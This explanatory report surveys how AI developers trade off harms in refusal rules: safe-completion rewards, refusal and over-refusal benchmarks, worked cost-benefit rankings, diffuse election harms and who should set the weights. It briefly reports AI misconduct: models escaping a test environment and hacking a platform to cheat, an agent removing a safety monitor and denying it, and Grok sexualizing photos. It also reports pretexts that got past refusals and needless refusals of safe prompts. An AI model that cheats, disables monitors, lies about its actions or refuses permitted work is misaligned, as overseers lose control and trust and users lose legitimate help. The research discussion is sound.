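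Google's separate guidelines for its Gemini app cover factual errors that could seriously damage someone's health, safety or finances. A wrong election date doesn't do that, but in 2024 Google stopped Gemini from answering many questions about elections and sent people to its search engine instead. This reduces the risk of misleading voters but also withholds correct answers, and each voter loses little only because they can easily search for the answer.

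Anyone can download Llama 4, and Meta can't supervise copies on other people's computers, so its policy for the model is addressed to users. The policy groups banned uses under headings such as breaking the law or violating rights, risking death or bodily harm, and deceiving people. Bodily harm has its own heading, while election disinformation would come under deception.

In August 2025 Reuters published details of Meta's internal rules for its own chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. The rules permitted romantic conversations with children, statements that demeaned people because of a protected characteristic such as race, and false claims about real people if the chatbot added that they were untrue. Yet the chatbots were not to give definitive medical, legal or financial advice. Readers of Meta's public policies could not have guessed that its staff had treated firm legal advice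 from a chatbot as less acceptable than flirting with a child. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about romantic conversations with children.

Microsoft published a 37-page draft code for its own models in September 2026, which should guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Its guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, 2026). The draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). A model that resists shutdown may not injure anyone that day, but people lose their means of stopping whatever it does next, much as a country loses its protection against wrongful imprisonment when its judges are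 bullied.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases and otherwise gives reasons for the behavior Anthropic wants.

### From flat refusal to a partial answer

For years, companies mostly trained models to judge a request and then either comply or refuse. This works badly for information that has both good and bad uses. Someone who asks how much current will ignite a firework may be planning a display or an explosion, and the wording may not show which.

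In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (August 2025), Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI described how the company trained GPT-5 to judge its answer instead of the user's intentions. One grader scores how helpful the answer is, and another scores how safe it is. The reward r is the product of the helpfulness score h and the safety score s, both between 0 and 1:

r = h × s

Suppose full instructions for the firework question score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which multiply to 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which multiply to 0.1. A reply that explains general safety standards and suggests a licensed professional might score 0.6 and 1, which multiply to 0.6, so training favors this partial answer.

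Multiplying helpfulness by safety rules out an answer on safety grounds only when its safety score is zero. An answer with a small safety problem could score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, giving it a total of 0.72, which is higher than the fully safe reply's score. Whoever decides how many points to deduct for a slight privacy breach, compared with a slight risk of injury, is therefore ranking those harms. Yuan and colleagues found that the method made answers more helpful and the remaining failures less severe, especially for requests with both good and bad uses.

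The Model Spec contains many partial answers. A user who wants to forge a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim should get a refusal and advice on how to appeal. A user who asks for the mayor's personal phone number should get the office number. But OpenAI considered a hard refusal appropriate for a request to grow a dangerous pathogen from a tiny sample. Partial answers work best when the model can separate the legitimate part of a request from the dangerous part. The necessity step in a court's proportionality test also requires this separation.

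Users strongly prefer partial answers, which give general information without usable detail, to flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng et al., 2025), 480 people rated 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Partial answers cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, and people's actual reasons for asking made little difference to their reactions. The nine models tested rarely gave partial answers on their own. The study measured satisfaction but not safety, and a patient attacker might still assemble something dangerous from several partial answers.

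### Which harms models refuse

Two benchmarks from 2024 compared refusals across many kinds of harm. SORRY-Bench contains 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics. Models were most likely to refuse to help with harassment or crimes against children, while many readily gave legal advice. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. Models also refused less often there when asked for advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine and law.

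OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety report that accompanied the model in August 2025, gives newer figures by type of harm. The company tested its models on difficult conversations that resembled real use and measured how often an answer broke none of its content rules:

| Type of request | GPT-5 (thinking) | o3, an earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 96% | 96% |
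| Instructions for self-harm | 96% | 86% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 91% | 83% |
| Personal data | 88% | 83% |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 79% | 72% |
| Threatening harassment | 76% | 67% |

These figures count a safe partial answer as a success, so they are not quite refusal rates. They also exaggerate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard conversations. The order fits the idea that models protect bodies and children better than property. But threatening harassment comes last even though it can precede violence, and some categories may contain harder conversations than others.

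Even for bodily harm, models can be poor at judging how serious a risk is. McBain and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinical experts sort 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered any question at the highest level, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. For questions in between, the chance of a direct answer did not meaningfully follow the experts' ratings.

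Protection against election harm was weaker. Williams and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models 2,200 requests for material that a British election disinformation campaign could use, such as fake social media posts. Most of the models broadly complied. The few that refused also refused harmless requests about elections, and they were more likely to refuse to write from a right-wing perspective. Refusals meant to protect an election can therefore also cause some political harm.

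In a September 2025 test of economic harm, Reuters and a Harvard researcher asked six leading chatbots to write scam emails aimed at elderly people. The chatbots often refused at first, but complied when the testers claimed to be doing research or writing a novel. When the team sent some of the emails to 108 older volunteers, about 11 percent clicked on a link.

Models also protect intellectual property unevenly. In a January 2026 paper, Ahmed and colleagues tried to get four models to reproduce copyrighted books. Without jailbreaking, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77 percent of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 about 70 percent. GPT-4.1 needed many attempts and stopped after about 4 percent. OpenAI's decision to make copyright a root rule may have contributed to GPT-4.1's lower figure, though the experiment cannot show that.

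These studies used different prompts, models and standards, so they don't provide a single ranking. Companies have since replaced most of the models. Together, the studies suggest that models refuse most reliably when a request openly names a grave harm, and less reliably when the harm is fraud, copying or political deception under a plausible pretext.

### Needless refusals

A refusal can also do harm. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Llama 2, Meta's model at the time, fully refused 38 percent of them and partly refused another 22 percent.

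OR-Bench, from 2024, extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. Models that refused more toxic requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of nearly 0.9 between the two rankings. Much of those models' apparent safety advantage therefore came from refusing more requests of every kind. This link may have weakened since, because safe partial answers are meant to break it.

Needless refusals are a diffuse harm. Each one wastes a few minutes of a user's time or, occasionally, withholds important medical information, and few people complain. A company will hear about one dangerous answer that reaches the newspapers much sooner than about a million unhelpful ones, so it has a reason to refuse too much regardless of which harm is greater. Competition gives it a reason to refuse less, since annoyed users can switch to another chatbot.

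### What models choose when they have to choose

Refusal tests show whether a model avoids a harm, but not how much of another harm it would accept to do so. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure such exchange rates. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, in both orders, and fitted a score to each outcome. The model's chance of preferring outcome A to outcome B is:

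P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)))

Here μ is the average value the model places on an outcome, σ² is how much that value varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model is equally likely to choose either outcome. The scores fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, so the larger models' preferences were more consistent.

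To compare different quantities, the team assumed that the value of N units of something rises with the logarithm of N:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

They fitted a and b separately for each good, such as the lives of people from a particular country. An exchange rate is the quantities at which two goods have equal value. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to treat one Japanese life as worth about ten American lives. It also appeared to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

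No company had published such a ranking, and OpenAI's rules don't contain it. If the rates are real, a model could have preferences about whose harm matters that nobody chose and no refusal test would reveal. The logarithm also matters, because it means that going from one death to ten adds as much disvalue as going from 100,000 to a million. A cost-benefit analyst would count the second step as 100,000 times larger.

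In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenged the finding, arguing that small changes in how researchers pose such questions can produce very different results. When they let GPT-4o rate two outcomes as equally good instead of forcing it to pick one, it mostly treated lives from different countries as equal. Forced choices can make a slight leaning, or a habit of wording, look like a firm exchange rate.

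This criticism seems right about the size of the rates. GPT-4o probably wouldn't state or defend the view that one Japanese life is worth ten American ones. But the leaning may still matter when a model has to choose. An agent that schedules ambulances can't send the same vehicle to two places, so researchers should test that kind of decision directly instead of inferring it from abstract questions.

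Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, tested more realistic conflicts. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to 12 models from four companies. The models disagreed substantially in over 70,000 cases. Frequent violations of OpenAI's published rules by its own models were also five to 13 times more common in those cases. Disagreement among models is therefore a useful sign that a rule is vague or conflicts with another one.

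### Writing the weights down

SafetyAnalyst, a system that Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, shows how it weighs harms against benefits. For each request, a language model lists the people an answer could affect, the harmful and beneficial actions that might follow, and the effects of each action. It labels the effects by how likely, severe and immediate they are. A formula with 28 adjustable weights then combines them into one harmfulness score.

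A simplified, invented version for the request for a stranger's address might use only likelihood and severity. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the user will assault the stranger, which counts as 500 points of harm, and a 90 percent chance that someone will deliver court papers on time, which counts as 4 points of benefit:

0.01 × 500 − 0.9 × 4 = 5 − 3.6 = 1.4

The score is above zero, so the model declines. If the company counted an assault as 300 points, the score would be 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, and the model would give the address. Anyone who disagrees can point to the number they would change, which is impossible when the same judgment is implicit in a model's training.

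Li and colleagues trained a smaller model on 18.5 million such labels for 19,000 requests. It scored 0.81 on a standard measure of accuracy at recognizing harmful prompts, on which 1 is perfect, while earlier systems scored below 0.72. Li and colleagues fitted the system's weights to existing judgments about which requests were harmful, so the weights reproduce those judgments without showing that they were right. The system also examines one request at a time, so it will tend to miss damage that appears only after a million similar answers.

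### Where behavior departs from the rules

OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. In March 2026 it gave these reasons: training may lag behind a new rule, it may accidentally teach the wrong behavior, it can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answer in training for a reason that fails elsewhere. That month, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) released tests for measuring the gap. OpenAI reports broad improvement from model to model, but says older models look slightly worse because the tests apply newer rules to them.

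Outside researchers have also found gaps. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about how models should behave, and found that compliance differed by up to 20 percent between companies. Other models judged the responses, so some of the difference may reflect how those judges interpreted the rules.

The gap between policy and practice was largest for a rights harm. xAI's policy banned pornographic images of real people and the sexualization of children, but around the start of 2026, people used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

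Agents can also cause harm that nobody requested. Hürriyet Daily News reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In October, according to Constantin, OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A model that refuses every hacking request in a benchmark could still act in these ways, because refusal tests measure only how a model responds when a user asks for something harmful.

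## How should risk frameworks and refusal rules trade diffuse harms against concrete ones?

One fake news story from a chatbot does almost no damage to an election, but a million of them might do a lot. A refusal rule applies to every similar request, so it can't allow one story and forbid a million. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to consider everyone who will send that request, and decide how much weight to give a harm spread across many people compared with a harm to one person.

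### A refusal rule covers everyone who asks

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people write to it. For example, if a user asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, Claude should imagine 1,000 different people sending that message. A few may want to hurt someone, but most are curious or want to avoid an accident, and the facts are easy to find elsewhere, so Claude should probably answer.

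Anthropic adds that Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others, and that other tasks are fine even if most users mean ill. A short calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose the answer is worth B to each honest user, and each malicious user who gets it does extra harm H. If a share q of the users are malicious, refusing is better when:

q × H > (1 − q) × B

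Suppose B is $10. If each malicious user causes one death, which American regulators would value at $14.2 million, the company should refuse once more than about one user in 1.4 million is malicious. If each steals $100, the limit is one in 11. If each does only $5 of harm, the model should answer unless more than two thirds of users are malicious.

H includes only the harm the answer adds. If nine out of ten people who are refused would get the same help from another chatbot, refusing prevents roughly a tenth of the harm.

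Deciding which requests count as similar is harder. Anthropic wants Claude to hesitate over a request for detailed, step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, because the mix of people asking changes with the phrasing. The mix also changes as people learn which phrasings work. If scammers discover that "I'm writing a novel" gets them a convincing scam email, more of the people who say it will be scammers.

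*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) labels hacking requests by five properties, including how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. It then applies three example policies to the labels. Two companies could therefore agree about who is asking and on every label, but still disagree about whether to answer if they used different policies.

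For diffuse harms, looking at one request at a time can be badly misleading. Suppose that a million fabricated news stories together create a 1 percent chance of lasting damage to a region's institutions. If each story contributes equally, its share is:

0.01 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 100 million

Nobody would refuse a single request over a risk that small. But the company's rule applies to all million requests, so its effect is the full 1 percent, minus whatever users would have obtained elsewhere. The stories may also contribute unequally. Perhaps the first 100,000 do nothing, and the damage starts when readers stop believing any local report. No single story would then have a meaningful share of the damage, but the rule would still have an effect, much as Parfit's torturers together cause agony, though no one notices any single turn of the switch.

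### Four requests, a million times each

This example uses invented figures to compare rival ways of weighing these harms. A company's model receives a million requests of each of four types. The safety team can build only one reliable filter at a time, so it has to choose which type to filter first. The table shows what would happen if the model answered every request.

| Request | Deaths and injuries | Other harm | Benefit |
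|---|---|---|---|
| How much of a common painkiller is dangerous | 9 deaths | None counted | 4 deaths prevented |
| A private person's home address | 1 death, 50 moderate injuries | 200,000 people's addresses exposed against their wishes | Court papers delivered and relatives found, worth $10 million |
| A letter posing as the recipient's bank | None | 20,000 people lose $5,000 each | Fraud training, worth $1 million |
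| A fabricated local news story before an election | None | 3 million voters misled | Satire and teaching, worth $1 million |

The news stories might falsely report that the town's hospital will close unless a ballot measure passes.

### Bodily harm first

One proposal ranks bodily harm above any amount of other harm (lexical priority), because death is permanent and people need their health for almost everything else they care about. The rule is also hard for a company to bend, since managers following it can't trade a user's life for subscription revenue or rank a real death below a vaguely described social harm.

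The overdose requests come first, with five deaths after subtracting those prevented. The address requests come second, with one death. The other two types tie at zero, so a lower-ranked harm has to break the tie. If that harm is lost money, the fraud letters come third and the election stories last.

The problem with this rule is that it ignores how large each harm is. If the letters had taken $5,000 each from 20 million people instead of 20,000, the overdose filter would still come first. It would come first even if the answers caused only two more deaths than they prevented. The order also depends on counting the deaths prevented. A team that counted only the deaths caused would refuse the overdose questions even if answering them saved more lives overall.

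### One scale of expected harm

A second approach turns everything into money and multiplies by probability, as regulators do. Small harms to many people then count, and so do the benefits of answering. Using $14.2 million for a death and $667,000 for a moderate injury, with invented prices of $100 for an exposed address and $10 for a misled voter, the net harms are:

- Overdose: (9 − 4) × $14.2 million = $71 million
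- Address: $14.2 million + 50 × $667,000 + 200,000 × $100 − $10 million ≈ $58 million
- Fraud: 20,000 × $5,000 − $1 million = $99 million
- Election: 3,000,000 × $10 − $1 million = $29 million

Fraud now comes first, followed by overdose, address and election. Many people would object to putting stolen money above five deaths, particularly when banks might refund some of it. The order also depends on the dollar value assigned to exposing an address. Raising it from $100 to $310 would move the address requests from third place to first, and nobody has good evidence for either figure.

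### Scale, scope and irremediability

The UN Guiding Principles assess an impact by how grave it is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to put right. A company can apply these factors without putting a price on the harm. They also give weight to rights and permanent losses, which a company can easily miss if it measures harm in money.

The grades here, from 1 to 3, are one possible reading. Scale is the worst thing that happens to any one person.

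| Request | Scale | Scope | Irremediability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Overdose | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Election | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Fraud | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The address requests rank first because one person's death sets the grade for scale and 200,000 exposed addresses set the grade for scope. This is slightly absurd, since nearly all the people at those addresses come to no physical harm. A careful assessor could grade the death and the exposures separately, but would then need a way to combine the two grades.

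The three factors also measure only severity. An assessor who leaves out likelihood will treat a remote disaster like a probable one.

### Minimum protections, with weighing above them

A company could instead set a minimum protection for each kind of harm and weigh costs and benefits only where no minimum is at stake. It might adopt these four:

- No answer may expose anyone to an added risk of death above 1 in 10,000, the yearly limit that Britain's safety regulator uses for the public.
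- The model may not give a private person's address to a stranger without that person's consent.
- The model may not help anyone take money by deception.
- The model may not write invented news for publication as fact in the month before an election.

Most requests for addresses, fraud letters and election stories would breach one of these protections. The overdose answers would not, since nine deaths among a million users is a risk of about 1 in 111,000. Ranking the breaches by net harm puts fraud letters first, addresses second and election stories third. The overdose answers come last. The first protection would still stop the model from giving a dose to a user who has said she wants to die, because her risk is far higher than the average.

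This approach prevents a company from imposing unlimited risk on a few people for everyone else's convenience. It also protects elections without assigning them a value. Anthropic's constitution is structured similarly. It sets hard constraints for a few cases, and in other cases Claude is meant to weigh the probability, severity, reversibility and breadth of a harm, among other things. It ranks widespread harm to society as generally worse than contained harm.

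But the results depend mostly on the minimum protections, and somebody has to choose them. A team that set the bodily limit at 1 in a million would refuse the overdose questions too. Minimums can also conflict, as they do for the woman who needs a boyfriend's address because her sister has taken an overdose there. If the company lets one minimum override another, it has to rank harms again.

### A division of labor

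The last proposal has the model refuse only requests that would hurt identifiable people, and leaves diffuse harms to monitoring, product limits and law. A model that sees one conversation can detect a fraud letter but not 5,000 other requests for stories about the same ballot measure. A monitoring team can detect those requests and limit how many stories one account produces.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) supports this approach for a gradual loss of human control. Because no single AI system or event causes it, much of the risk management would have to happen "downstream", in how society absorbs AI and makes sure people's needs are still met.

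The filters now go to the fraud, overdose and address cases, in order of net harm. The election stories go to the monitoring team.

This works only if the monitoring team exists and has the power to act. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and into usage rules and investigations, which can't force the company to delay a release. Monitoring also does little if a million people each ask for one story, since no account looks suspicious. And a company that lets anyone download its model can't monitor how people use it.

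### Adding a 1 percent chance of lasting damage

Now suppose that the million election stories also carry a 1 percent chance of lasting institutional damage. In this invented case, officials stop fearing the voters and neglect the region's hospitals, and 1,000 people die over the next 20 years who would otherwise have lived. The expected loss is:

0.01 × 1,000 = 10 deaths

10 × $14.2 million = $142 million

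The election stories' net harm rises from $29 million to $171 million.

| Proposal | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily harm first | Overdose, address, fraud, election | Election, overdose, address, fraud |
| One scale | Fraud, overdose, address, election | Election, fraud, overdose, address |
| Scale, scope and irremediability | Address, overdose, election, fraud | Election, address, overdose, fraud |
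| Minimum protections | Fraud, address, election, overdose | Election, fraud, address, overdose |
| Division of labor | Fraud, overdose, address; monitoring handles election | The same, but election becomes more urgent for the monitoring team |

The result for bodily harm is the most surprising. A rule that seemed to rank elections last now ranks them first if it counts deaths that happen years later to people nobody can identify in advance. The ranking doesn't change if the rule counts only deaths that someone can trace to an AI's answer.

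On the money scale, the ranking depends on the assumed 1 percent chance of institutional decay. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the election stories' net harm is about $43 million and they stay in last place. At roughly 0.5 percent, they overtake fraud. Nobody can tell a 0.1 percent chance from a 1 percent chance here, so the calculation can't settle the order. Ranking by severity alone ignores probability, so even a one-in-a-million chance would put the election stories at the top.

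With the minimum protections, the extra risk changes the order but not the decision to refuse. This is an advantage when the probability is unknown, but it depends on the company deciding in advance that fabricated election news is unacceptable.

### The case for more weight on diffuse harms

The 1,000 deaths are invented, but some researchers think that small harms from AI could slowly accumulate into something much worse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to a catastrophe from which humanity can't recover. On the "decisive" route, an extremely capable AI system causes a sudden disaster. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions weaken a society until it can't survive a shock it could once have absorbed.

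Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source can't agree on what is happening, and governments too busy with their own crises fail to coordinate. Greenhouse gas emissions are similar, since each one seems minor but together they change the climate.

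If Kasirzadeh is right, the severity of a harm depends on what has already happened. A fake news story, for example, does more harm in a town that has lost its newspaper. A taxonomy that scores each harm separately would therefore underrate them all, and separate rules for "social" and "catastrophic" risks would miss harms that build up across the two.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The second is that nobody can predict how so many small disruptions will interact. Kasirzadeh treats this as a reason to build monitoring for early warnings. That is sensible, but it doesn't tell a company how much weight to give a danger that monitoring hasn't detected yet.

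*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already the case in some oil-rich states. Companies that keep humans in charge may lose to rivals that don't, so each step away from human control can make sense to whoever takes it.

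Some remedies could make the problem worse. If the government supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, those people depend on the government instead of employers, and the government has also lost some of its reasons to care about them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of new laws. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

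Their argument supports giving diffuse harms more weight in risk frameworks, but gives little support for doing so in refusal rules. Human influence could fade even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked. A million requests to automate a payroll office might shift more power away from workers than a million fake stories would, but it would be unreasonable for a chatbot to refuse to help with payroll. Kasirzadeh proposes something closer to a division of labor, with central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings.

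### The case for caution

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both accounts for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening to them and organize, vote, strike or refuse to use things, any of which can slow or reverse a trend. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect companies to use their growing economic power to weaken it. Jedlička also argues that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict, so the paper is a better reason to doubt any one forecast than to assume that diffuse harms will stay small.

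A lack of evidence about cause and effect is a more practical problem. A chatbot's answer can damage an institution only if someone believes the answer, acts on it and thereby changes something that matters, but researchers usually measure only the answer.

The best recent measurements concern voting. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit founded by Gardner, commissioned a test of seven AI services before the November midterm elections. The nonprofit and Gardner (2026) reported the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The American broadcaster NPR covered it in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The researchers took their questions from Google's most common search suggestions and had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October.

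In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The researchers judged that 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or voting on the wrong day. On these questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it had compared the interface with the website and found similar answers.

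Should a company simply refuse such questions? At the average rates, a million answers would include 59,000 that could mislead a voter and 861,000 with no outdated or inaccurate fact:

861,000 / 59,000 ≈ 15

Refusing them all is better only if a misleading answer does more than about 15 times as much harm as withholding a good one. That is possible, since someone who misses a deadline loses their vote, while someone who gets no answer can usually check an official website. For Claude, the threshold would be only about five times, if the same proportion of its errors could mislead. A short answer with a link to the local election office would probably be better than either option.

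The test doesn't show how many people missed a vote, or whether they would have found worse information by searching. Other tests used different questions and found different error rates, but those rates don't measure damage to an election either. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, and Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, described a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated.

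One finding does fit the idea that small harms contribute to one another. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a Washington Post analysis of more than 3,000 AI-made guides, found that the chatbots often got their errors from websites that also appeared to be partly AI-made.

Another reason for caution is that anyone who decides which statements damage democracy can favor one political side, even without meaning to. The nonprofit's test included common attacks on Democratic candidates but apparently had no matching set for Republicans. A model tuned only on those questions might protect Democratic candidates better than Republican ones. In an earlier British test, the models that refused to produce election disinformation were also more likely to refuse to write from a right-wing perspective.

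NPR also ran a small test, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). A reporter posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. Saying that the voter was "in a hurry" got around most of the refusals, and four chatbots then gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but not to the independent. A refusal this easy to bypass protects hardly anyone and mostly withholds help from people who accept the first answer.

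Withholding information also causes diffuse social harm. In the nonprofit's test, 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion, gave a chatbot an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidates best matched his values (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Friends who knew more about local politics agreed with the chatbot's reasoning. Rand warned that chatbots tend to mirror a user's biases, but many voters in a race like that would be guessing without such help.

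*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses old chat logs to measure how users react to refusals. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, which creates a kind of natural experiment. Kireyev applied the method to 15 models. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to keep using the chatbot. The others showed no clear effect. These results suggest that refusals can drive away a company's customers, but they don't measure what users lose when they give up.

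### Who may set the weights?

AI companies now write the rules and know best what their products can do, but Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain why companies' choices may be skewed. A company has reason to protect its customers, who can leave or sue. It has less reason to prevent harm to everyone else, and if rivals are racing to release products, it may lose the lead by being cautious. Diffuse harms fall mostly on people who aren't customers, so competition is likely to lead companies to give these harms too little weight. All three researchers worked at OpenAI at the time, and they note that real companies also care about more than profit.

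A company also has its own interests to protect. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to consider legal, political and reputational harm to Anthropic, but otherwise not to favor the company's interests when helping people. It also says Anthropic may use some narrower guidelines in training without publishing them widely, in which case people outside the company can't dispute how those guidelines weigh harms.

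Courts are good at enforcing a minimum protection for someone who can show an injury, but they are poorly suited to setting weights for diffuse harms, because many cases about such harms fail under the rules on who may sue.

A legislature can act for people who don't know that they have been harmed, and voters can replace its members. But those members have a personal stake in chatbots' answers about elections, and in the United States the First Amendment limits what they can require. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters* suggests a law that would require each company to have a policy on elections and voting advice, with independent auditors checking both the policy and the quality of the answers. Lawmakers would not have to decide which answers are right, though the auditors would still need a standard for what counts as bias.

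The public has the best claim to a say in how harms are weighed, since it bears them. It also has little trust in the AI companies that choose the weights today. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. According to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*, only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, compared with 43 percent for independent experts, and more than 70 percent supported government regulation.

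Of the 20 possible harms listed in the same survey, job loss worried the most people (64 percent), followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves (56 percent) and misinformation (52 percent). Experts may see things differently, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds wide gaps between their views of AI and the public's, including on jobs, the economy and healthcare.

Americans worry more about AI's risks to society than about its risks to themselves. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40.3 percent considered generative AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 23 percent said the same about the risk to themselves. A framework that counted only harms people expect to suffer personally would miss much of this concern. Worry about AI also does not seem to be partisan. Clearer Thinking asked people to rate 16 concerns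 about AI and found that political alignment had no significant effect on how worried they were overall.

Turning these percentages into weights would still be a mistake. Anthropic counted anyone who rated a worry at 2 or more out of 5, so mild unease counts as much as dread. People may also worry about job loss because they think it is likely, rather than because they think it is worse than a terrorist attack. A more useful survey would ask people to make trade-offs. For example, it could ask whether they would accept 59,000 misleading answers about voting to keep 861,000 good ones, and whether they would still accept them if most of the misled voters lived in one town.
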